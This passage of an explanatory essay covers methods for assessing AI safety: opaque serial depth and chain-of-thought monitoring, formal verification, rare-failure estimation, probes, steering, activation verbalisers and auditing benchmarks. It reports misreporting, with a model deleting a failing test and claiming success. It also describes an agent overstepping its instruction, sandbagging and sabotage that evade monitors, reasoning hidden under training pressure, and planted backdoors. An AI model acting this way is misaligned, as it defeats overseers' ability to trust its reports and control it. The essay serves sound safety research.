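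Anthropic releases new models so often that it presents its argument about alignment risk as a list of changes since the previous model. For Mythos 5.2, advances in capability weakened some of the supporting claims, but the company judged that the conclusion still held. thezvi largely agrees but worries that this method could lead the company to rely on an argument for too long, because each small change is easy to dismiss. A repair to the *Sultana* similarly made its valid boiler certificate irrelevant.

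Connecting a model to new systems can affect its safety as much as changing its parameters. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A chatbot without access to the alerts could have misread the instruction the same way without doing harm. A safety test therefore applies to a model together with its tools and permissions.

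### What AI developers can do that doctors cannot

Developers of AI also have some large advantages over doctors and engineers. They can record every internal value while a model works, whereas de Havilland had nothing comparable for an airliner in service. During training, for example, Mythos Preview had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about grading, but the activation verbaliser's descriptions of its internal values referred to a grader over roughly a tenth of the text. Anthropic did not check whether this influenced the decision.

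Researchers can also run a model again from the same starting point. A doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time, so trials must compare different groups of people. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has several models continue from the same point. Another model simulates the responses of any tools. Developers can repeat this millions of times and change one thing at a time, as peralice did by adding a single line. The method reduces the artificial signs that a model is being tested, but inconsistent responses from the simulated tools can still reveal the test.

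A third advantage is that researchers can alter part of a working model and see what changes, as they did in the suppression experiment on Mythos Preview. A trial can establish that a drug causes an outcome, but doctors can't switch off one biological step inside a patient, observe the result and then restore it. Researchers do something like this in mice, but animal results can mislead badly, as TGN1412 showed. AI researchers can run such experiments on the model they intend to release.

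Finally, developers can control access much more tightly than a drug company can. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of Mythos Preview before allowing wide internal use on 24 February 2026. In April it gave the model to a few partners, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered at two levels of access, with stronger safeguards on the version for the general public.

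When a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can also withdraw it from every customer at once. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. Withdrawal stops further harm from the model but doesn't undo what the model has already done.

### When a release cannot be taken back

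A developer loses all of this control if it publishes a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. It can't monitor, update or switch off the copies on other people's computers. Anyone with modest skill can train away the safeguards or connect the model to new tools. Thieves who steal a private model's weights can do the same.

Konrad and colleagues suggest treating each use of a freely distributed model as a separate deployment, with its own responsible organisation. This makes sense for a hospital that builds a downloaded model into its systems, because the hospital can test that use and stop it. It does little about a user who wants to cause harm and answers to nobody. The restrictions on thalidomide in the United States depended on registered doctors and pharmacies controlling who received it, but nobody controls who receives published weights. Before publishing, a developer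 should therefore test what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

### Which lessons survive?

CAST showed that researchers should measure the outcome people care about, and this applies to every kind of model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. In one of its examples, reported by Ryan, a model refuses every question about suicide. Such a model could score well on a test that counts refusals while failing people who need help, much as encainide suppressed irregular heartbeats while more patients died.

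Drug trials are a good guide for testing narrow models. A model that checks X-rays for one disease takes one kind of input, chooses from a short list of answers and can't take actions. There is little reason to think it could tell a trial from normal use, or would behave differently if it could. London's approach of trials, restricted use and continued monitoring works almost unchanged for such models, if hospitals treat a retrained model as a new product and watch for the same mistake at many sites.

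A failure rate from testing is a much less reliable prediction for a general assistant that has limited permissions and runs on its developer's computers. It can still help compare models, since OpenAI found that models that did better on its test of warnings also tended to do better in real use. The lessons from engineering apply more reliably. Steamboat owners made boilers safer with a pump that kept the water level up, whatever the true cause of explosions was. Developers can similarly limit an assistant's permissions, widen access in stages and keep the ability to withdraw it. Most of this protection would remain even if the model recognised every test.

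The comparisons with drugs and machines work much less well for an agent with broad access to important systems. Its clean record may come from tests it recognised as tests, and its first serious failure may be irreversible. A staged release helps less, because a misaligned model might behave well until the stakes are higher. The developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, either from its internal activity or from firm limits on what it is able to do. If the weights are published, the developer can rely only on limits on the model's abilities, and those limits must hold even after strangers retrain it and give it any tools they choose.

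## Which limits on a model's computation can be proved or measured?

Some limits follow from a network's architecture or from arithmetic on its parameters. They hold whatever the model has learned, so a misaligned model can't get around them by spotting tests and behaving well during them. One such limit is on how much a language model can compute before it has to output text.

### Thinking without writing

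A model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. A single pass can do a vast number of calculations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence, where each step needs the result of the one before. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, results from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes, so a model that needs more sequential steps than one pass allows has to write a token and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, concludes that long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the written text, where people can look for signs of trouble.

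In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of its longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through a step people can read. They measure this length by breaking the network into simple operations on at most two numbers each. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time, and then their totals. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

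The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron replaces negative results with zero.

- First hidden layer: one multiplication and one switch, 2 steps.
- Second hidden layer: one multiplication, a sum of four numbers and one switch, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- Output: one multiplication and a sum of four numbers, 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

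The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. A cleverer arrangement might compute the same function in fewer steps, and nobody has a practical way to find the shortest one for a large network. The count is therefore an upper bound, which is the useful direction for safety. If a task needs more steps in a row than the bound, the model cannot do it in its head. (The definition also limits the size of the arrangement, since a gigantic table of every question and its answer would need very few steps.)

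### The depth of real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of Google's open Gemma 3 models. The bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the non-profit Redwood Research, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

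depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers the network carries for each token), and S is the length of the text in tokens. An invented model with 100 layers and a width of 16,384 (2¹⁴), processing a text of about a million tokens (2²⁰), has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the width adds only 400 steps, while doubling the number of layers adds 9,300. Developers have mostly made models reason for longer by letting them write more, so depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

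Other designs could change this quickly. A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times, so two loops would give the invented model an opaque depth of 18,600. A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing tokens. A thousand such steps would give a depth of 9.3 million, with no text to read until the end. If a model can store internal activity in a memory and work on it again later, its layout sets no bound on this depth. By contrast, a team of agents that exchange messages in ordinary text has no more opaque depth than a single agent, even if the team reasons for days.

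These figures depend on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole passage at once, then revises it in up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at no more than 23,571 if people can understand the intermediate drafts, compared with 21,235 for a similar model that writes one token at a time. If people can't understand the drafts, the depth is roughly 48 times greater. Both 23,571 and 21,235 exceed 17,000, but the two teams count operations differently, and DeepMind's automatic calculator gave a figure about 28 per cent too high for Gemma 3 when Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked it by hand. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want companies with secret designs to report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way.

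Their own measure also has a fault, which they acknowledge. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long chains of trivial calculations that probably don't help it reason. Still, developers can work out the depth from a model's design before training starts, when they can know very little else about its safety.

### When written reasoning stops being informative

A low depth doesn't guarantee that monitors will catch a model planning something harmful. In gdmalignment (2026), *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's safety team points out that the argument shows only that the relevant information must exist somewhere in the written reasoning. People can find it only if the task is too long for the model to do in one pass and the words keep their ordinary meanings.

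Decent evidence supports the argument when a task is hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe experiments in which models that could do a task well only by writing out their reasoning struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi similarly reports that Google's newest large model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive, but then does worse on hard tasks.

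The depth argument offers less assurance about easy tasks, and many harmful acts are easy. For example, a programming agent needs very little reasoning to delete a test that its code fails. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations, and could sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI saw no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the danger may mostly be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. We would expect this from the depth argument, though the cases came from tests in which people had asked the model to hide.

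The public evidence can't settle whether Astra became harder to read because it is deeper or because it is more intelligent, and both explanations may be partly right. OpenAI's chief scientist has said its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributed the change to greater intelligence, not a new design, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Sheffield and colleagues think extra depth may well have contributed, because the models just before Astra could have been shallower than GPT-4, which leaves room for a two- or threefold increase. Depth limits how many steps a model can take without writing them down, but a more intelligent model may get more done in each step. Developers can also train a model to do several previously written steps in one pass without changing its depth.

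The second condition, that words keep their ordinary meanings, depends on training. Models' reasoning is readable because they learn to write by imitating people. Developers then reward them for solving problems, and the reward can change what they write. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, describes adding a monitor of the written reasoning to the reward. A little of this training made models behave better, but with too much of it they learned to hide their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate.

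If a developer penalises a model for admitting in its written reasoning that it cheats, and the admissions disappear, the model may have stopped cheating or may only have stopped mentioning it. Reading the reasoning isn't enough to tell which.

A penalty like this would not change the model's opaque serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately exclude such training from their measure because they want a number that people can agree on before training begins. A developer who relies on written reasoning therefore also needs a record showing that training did not penalize the model for what it wrote. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which thezvi quotes, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors and urges other companies to keep their models' reasoning transparent.

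### Proving what a small network will do

For small networks, researchers can use a method called formal verification to prove which answers the network will give for every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tried. Those answers can't be determined from a network's depth.

Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x + y)

b = max(0, x − y)

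output = a − b

Suppose a negative output would be dangerous. Testers could try a million pairs of inputs and still miss one that produces a negative output. The simplest proof method, interval bounds, passes whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x + y lies between 0 and 2, so does a. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

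This proves that the output never exceeds 2, but it doesn't rule out a negative output. The range is too wide because the method treats the two neurons as unrelated. An output of −1 is impossible because it would need a = 0, which happens only when x and y are both 0, and b = 1, which happens only when x is 1.

We can solve this by splitting the problem at the neuron that can be either on or off. If x is at least y, then b = x − y, and the output is (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y. If x is less than y, then b = 0 and the output is x + y. The output is never negative in either case, and the two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the network is safe in the required sense.

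Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The networks in the best-known real example, ACAS Xu, are that size. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its advice came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 neurons. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

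In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that splits a neuron into cases only when it has to. One requirement they tested was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, close and flying towards it. They proved this for all 42 networks they checked. For another requirement, about when a network may change its earlier advice, Reluplex found an input that broke the rule. An engineer can use either result, as a guarantee or as an exact example of the fault. Some checks ran out of time without producing a proof or a counterexample.

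### How far verification reaches in 2026

Later tools replace plain intervals with tighter bounds and use graphics processors to work on many cases at once. How large a network they can handle depends heavily on the claim being proved. They can realistically handle hundreds or thousands of neurons when the claim covers a wide region of inputs, as with ACAS Xu. If the claim is only that tiny changes to one input, such as a particular photograph, won't alter its label, they can manage networks with millions of parameters. One benchmark in the field's annual competition used an image network with about 138 million parameters. The largest open language models have a trillion or more, and their attention layers multiply internal values by one another, which makes the bounds looser at every layer.

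Better tools and faster computers may close some of that gap, but they won't supply the precise statement of what to prove that a proof also needs. The aircraft rule compares scores over a region described by five numbers. There is no obvious equivalent for "never gives dangerous advice", because the harm depends on who is asking and what they do next. A table of lethal doses, for example, helps both a nurse and a poisoner. Lee and colleagues observe that nobody builds generative models to a full specification of their behaviour, and that evaluators often have no settled right answer to compare the models' outputs with.

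A developer could define harm as whatever a second model, trained to recognise harmful text, flags. A proof would then show only that the second model never flags the first model's output, and would be subject to all the second model's mistakes. It also wouldn't rule out a user getting help with a dangerous project by splitting it into a dozen innocent-looking questions. At present, formal verification of language models is most practical for easily stated requirements that ordinary code can enforce without any proof about the network, such as the £100 limit on payments mentioned earlier.

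### Understanding that shortens a proof

Using Reluplex doesn't require understanding how a network works. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues showed that knowing something about the network's mechanism can make a proof much shorter. They called these shorter proofs "compact proofs".

They trained very small transformers to pick out the largest number in a list. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are

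64⁴ = 16,777,216

possible lists. The obvious way to prove how accurate the network is would be to run them all, which is possible here but hopeless for a network that reads whole pages.

The researchers knew roughly how the network works. It attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to most. They used this to prove that a list with several different smaller numbers can't bring the network closer to a wrong answer than some simpler list in which one smaller number is repeated. So they had to check only lists containing at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the list (where the network produces its answer) and the repeated smaller number. There are about 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, with a few variations of each.

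The shorter proof guaranteed an accuracy of about 98 per cent, while the network's true accuracy was above 99.9 per cent. Proofs that relied even more on the explanation, and checked even less, guaranteed about 83 per cent. The gap between the guaranteed and true accuracy is a fair measure of what the explanation leaves out. Much of the gap came from small irregularities in the parameters. Each had little effect, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which their effects all add up. The team identified this build-up as a major obstacle to proofs about larger models.

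Compact proofs also offer a way to judge between rival explanations. Researchers have proposed three explanations of how the networks trained on group operations, mentioned near the beginning, work. Wilson Wu, Gross and colleagues, who produced the third, turned it into a proof. It ran about three times faster than trying every input, and for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. They could get no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. People had found those explanations convincing, so a test that doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds right is an advance.

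However, accuracy is an average, so a guarantee of 98 per cent on 16.8 million lists allows more than 300,000 failures and doesn't identify them. That is fine for a toy model that compares numbers, but it would offer little reassurance if one of the failures could be a disaster.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, works on those rare failures and accepts a good estimate when a proof isn't feasible. It aims to calculate how often a model would do something from the way the model is built, without waiting for it to happen.

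Suppose researchers find that a model sends a harmful command only when three internal features are all active, and that each is active on one input in 1,000. If the features are independent, the command appears on

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹

of inputs, or one in a billion. A million tests would almost certainly never show it, and by the rule of three they could only establish that the rate is below about three in a million. Knowledge of the structure suggests a figure some 3,000 times lower. But it depends on the independence of the features, and if they tend to occur together, the true rate could be anywhere up to the limit the tests allow.

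In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried several methods of estimating how often small language models, with up to four layers, produce a rare token. They chose tokens that a model would produce between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and measured the true rates with billions of runs. Each method then had to estimate the rate with only 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually not produce the token at all.

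One method divides the model's final internal activity into two parts that it treats as roughly independent. It then combines the first part from one run with the second part from another, which turns 65,536 real cases into

65,536² ≈ 4.3 billion

artificial ones. A second method searches for inputs that push the model towards the rare token, then corrects its estimate for having looked in such unusual places. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search did best.

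That result counts slightly against estimating from structure, since the winning method relied on finding examples. That method would not help against a model that misbehaves only on a secret password, because no search is likely to find the password. An estimate from structure might still reveal that the network contains a mechanism that responds to one. Wu and Hilton concluded that stronger guarantees about the worst case will need new methods. Developers can't yet use this work to set a limit on a frontier model, but it is one of the few lines of research aimed directly at the failures that testing misses.

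### When an assumption gives way

Each of these limits depends on assumptions, some of them easy to overlook. A verification program may use exact numbers in its calculations, while the computer running the model rounds them. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this mismatch to find inputs that violated guarantees from such programs. A proof about an aircraft's network also doesn't protect against a faulty sensor that gives the network the wrong distance.

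Some results also rest on mathematical conjectures, and October 2026 was a bad month for one of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which someone has to set n switches to satisfy a list of rules that each involve up to three switches. The hypothesis held that the time needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists had relied on it since 1999. Then OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-produced refutation that a computer had checked, as Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and many others reported. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly

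exp(n / √log n)

For a million switches, √log n is only about 3.7. Dividing the exponent by ten would take a puzzle with around 10⁴³ switches. So the practical gain is small, but √log n grows without limit, which is enough to make the hypothesis false. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers had assumed the hypothesis, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę* on the Polish news site GeekWeek.

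One of the results that lost its support is a 2022 proof about language models by Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues. They showed that if a stronger version of the hypothesis was true, the time a standard attention layer takes must grow with the square of the length of the text. Disproving the original hypothesis also disproved the stronger version. A much faster attention layer may still be impossible, but that proof is no longer a reason to think so.

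The argument about written reasoning depends on a different conjecture. The upper bounds on depth are arithmetic, and the refutation doesn't affect them. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues also claim that a model with low depth can't plan much without writing out its reasoning. This claim relies on the widely held belief that some problems, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty, can't be solved in a small number of sequential steps, however much computation is done in parallel. Nobody has proved this. It is probably true, but many experts would have said the same about the Exponential Time Hypothesis in September. A developer who cites a model's depth as grounds for releasing it should list the conjecture among the assumptions, so that people know which decisions to reopen if a person or an AI disproves it.

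## What can partial readings of a model's internal states establish?

Researchers study a large model's internal activity to find evidence of the aims it has picked up, which limits on depth and proofs about small networks don't reveal. They can't interpret all of this activity, so they use tools that detect one property, alter one pattern or describe one moment of activity in words. The value of a reading depends on how often the tool is wrong about the particular fault people are worried about, and researchers often don't know this error rate.

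### How researchers train and check a probe

Suppose a team wants a probe for deception. It collects a few thousand answers that people have labelled honest or deceptive, runs the model on each one and records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

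Here w·h is the weighted total. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. The team then tests the probe on answers it held back. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

A high score on held-back answers can mislead because those answers usually resemble the training answers. If most of the deceptive examples are about money, the probe may have learned to detect talk of money rather than deception. A careful team also tests the probe on new subjects and new kinds of deception. The team can also train a second probe on random labels, since a probe flexible enough to match those may just memorise its examples.

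Probes have done well at detecting misbehavior in sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to misbehave when they encountered a trigger. Barez and colleagues describe one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple probes could predict whether the trigger had taken effect, with an AUROC above 0.99. However, the fault may have been unusually easy to detect because the researchers had trained it into the model deliberately.

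In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained probes on simple cases, such as a model following an instruction to lie. They then tested the probes on harder cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, they caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still judged this too weak to be a robust defence.

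A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about deception, at least on the kinds of cases tested. An unsuccessful probe shows much less, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that no weighted total can detect.

### What an alarm or a clear reading is worth

Now suppose a probe judges whole models. It catches 95 per cent of misaligned models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones. Before using it, a team thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its new model is misaligned. After the reading, the chance is

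clear reading: (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05 per cent

alarm: (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 49 per cent

A reading that raises no alarm makes misalignment about twenty times less likely. After an alarm, there is a roughly even chance that the model is misaligned, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

These figures are unreliable if nobody has validated the probe on the kind of misalignment at issue. The team may have measured the 95 per cent on models that researchers had trained to lie, but be worried about a model that developed bad aims on its own. If the probe flags such models no more often than aligned ones, the chance of misalignment stays at 1 per cent whatever the reading.

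The team may not know whether the probe works on these models. If it gives even odds that the probe works as advertised or not at all, the average catch rate is (0.95 + 0.01) / 2 = 48 per cent. A clear reading then gives

(0.01 × 0.52) / (0.01 × 0.52 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.53 per cent

This is ten times the risk the team would otherwise have reported. An alarm would still raise the chance to about 33 per cent, so doubts about validation weaken reassurance much more than they weaken a warning.

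A team also needs evidence of the false-alarm rate. By the rule of three, it would need to test about 300 sound models without one false alarm to show that the rate is at most 1 per cent, and nobody has 300 independently trained frontier models known to be sound. It is easier to collect enough examples for a probe that judges single answers, but at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a service that gives a billion honest answers a day would get 10 million false alarms a day.

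### Altering a pattern to see what it does

A probe can't show whether a model uses the pattern it detects. To find out, researchers change the pattern, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested. If v is the pattern's direction, which may come from a sparse autoencoder or from a comparison of contrasting prompts, they steer the model by replacing its activity h with

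h + αv

where α sets the strength and sign of the push. If v changes the behaviour as predicted and random directions of the same size don't, the pattern is not just a by-product in the cases tested. It may still be one cause among several.

A pattern may still matter even if changing it has no effect, because the same information may exist elsewhere in the network or later layers may compensate for the change.

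Reading a model's internal activity can reveal information missing from its answers, but acting on that information can be difficult. In a medical experiment reported in *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, including 144 that doctors had judged hazardous. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, identified 45.1 per cent of the hazards in its answers, yet a probe on its activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent. The researchers call the 53-point difference a gap between knowledge and action.

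The gap is probably real but much smaller than 53 points. An AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while 45.1 per cent is the share of hazards found, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. The program that marked the answers also searched for keywords and missed some indirectly worded warnings. A better version of that program raised the model's score to 72.9 per cent.

Some of the probe's success may also have come from detecting writing style. A doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a doctor had written the text would find 92 per cent of the hazards and clear 73 per cent of the harmless cases, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe did better than that.

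Basu and colleagues then tried to use the internal information to improve answers from Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model built to route its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts. For Qwen, they tried sparse autoencoder features and the average difference in activity between hazards the model had caught and those it had missed.

| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
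|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: caught-minus-missed direction, strongest push | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The hazard concepts did no better than random ones, so those corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. The features had no effect, though the team had trained its autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens of activity, and a better one might have worked. The last method was the only one in the table with a net benefit, but it left three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. A hospital could still use the probe as a separate alarm and have a nurse read the flagged cases, as Basu and colleagues suggest, without making the model correct itself.

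AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford University, tested steering more broadly. It compared ways of getting two of Google's small Gemma 2 models to work a given concept into their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that altered the models' internal activity, and features from sparse autoencoders did poorly. Orgad and colleagues cite the result as a reason for interpretability researchers to compare their tools with simpler alternatives.

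This is a strong argument against using features to control a cooperative model when a prompt would work. It applies less to their use in testing. A prompt works only if the model follows it, and telling a model that nobody is testing it may make it more suspicious. Researchers can instead suppress the internal pattern for test awareness, which doesn't require the model to believe them.

### Turning internal activity into text

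Probes detect only what researchers have thought to look for. Newer tools produce descriptions in ordinary language, which may mention something nobody expected. The activation verbaliser that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview is one half of such a tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tool works.

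The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activity at a single token and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, on the reasoning that a description must contain a lot of information about the activity if the activity can be rebuilt from it. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

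This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers test the descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the standing instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the change back into activity and added it to the model. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change to the activity had less effect. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something the model was using.

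Many of the details are false, though. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up what the model was planning.

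More training does not stop the verbaliser, the model that describes internal activity in words, from making false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased in several open models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen slowed the increase by training the verbaliser on the whole range of activity that would fit a description, instead of a single target.

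In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how much a reader could learn from the descriptions, using the tool's own reconstructor as the reader. When the alternatives came from other conversations, the reconstructor picked the right account in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same account with one claim made false, it picked the right one only 60.2 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance with 35 such comparisons.

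The experiment tested only one released tool, and only on claims about the conversation, which should be the easiest kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a reason to expect such results. The reconstructor needs only enough words to identify an internal state, and a sentence can do that without explaining what the state does.

A related tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, such as whether it is hiding a secret word. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that these oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on several auditing tasks. But an oracle may produce a plausible answer from hints in the question alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented and vague answers among the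 main problems. It also notes that an oracle can be hard to evaluate because it may recover the model's input text and answer from that. The paper's improvements made the oracles much more convenient to use but only slightly more capable.

An oracle's failure to find something is especially weak evidence that it is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how an oracle trained further on activity from models with hidden words can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor who trains an oracle to specialize might therefore get one that misses what it is supposed to find. With all of these tools, researchers should treat a surprising description as a lead to test by other means, and the absence of one rules out very little.

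### Looking for faults that researchers have planted

Auditing exercises test whether these tools help people reach the right conclusion. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Searching the training data was a powerful method by itself, so the exercise can't show how much examining the internals helped.

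Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger and more controlled comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

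With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the model's internals. It had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing.

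The agent often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool steered models towards honesty, but they often confessed to faults they didn't have. Success fell to 22.3 per cent with that tool.

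In some cases, internal evidence made a large difference. In one group, using ordinary conversation, the agent identified the model that opposed AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that didn't use the model's internals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same kind of model as Marks's teams. Agents with a natural language autoencoder discovered why the model behaved oddly, even without its training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible, and sparse autoencoders didn't help. The new tool did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found, but it helped them connect the biases to their common cause.

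The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. The hidden motive appeared in descriptions from just before the middle of the network but not in those from two-thirds of the way through, although particular biases often appeared in the later ones. An auditor who read only the later layer might have concluded that there was no hidden motive.

All of these models had deliberately planted faults, and the planting method affects how easily auditors can find them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that auditors using only conversation did better on models that more readily stated their planted bias (correlation 0.79). Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults planted through narrow extra training may leave clearer traces than faults that develop gradually. These success rates are useful for comparing tools, but they are not reliable estimates of how often auditors would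 catch a naturally misaligned model.

### Which tasks need a look inside?

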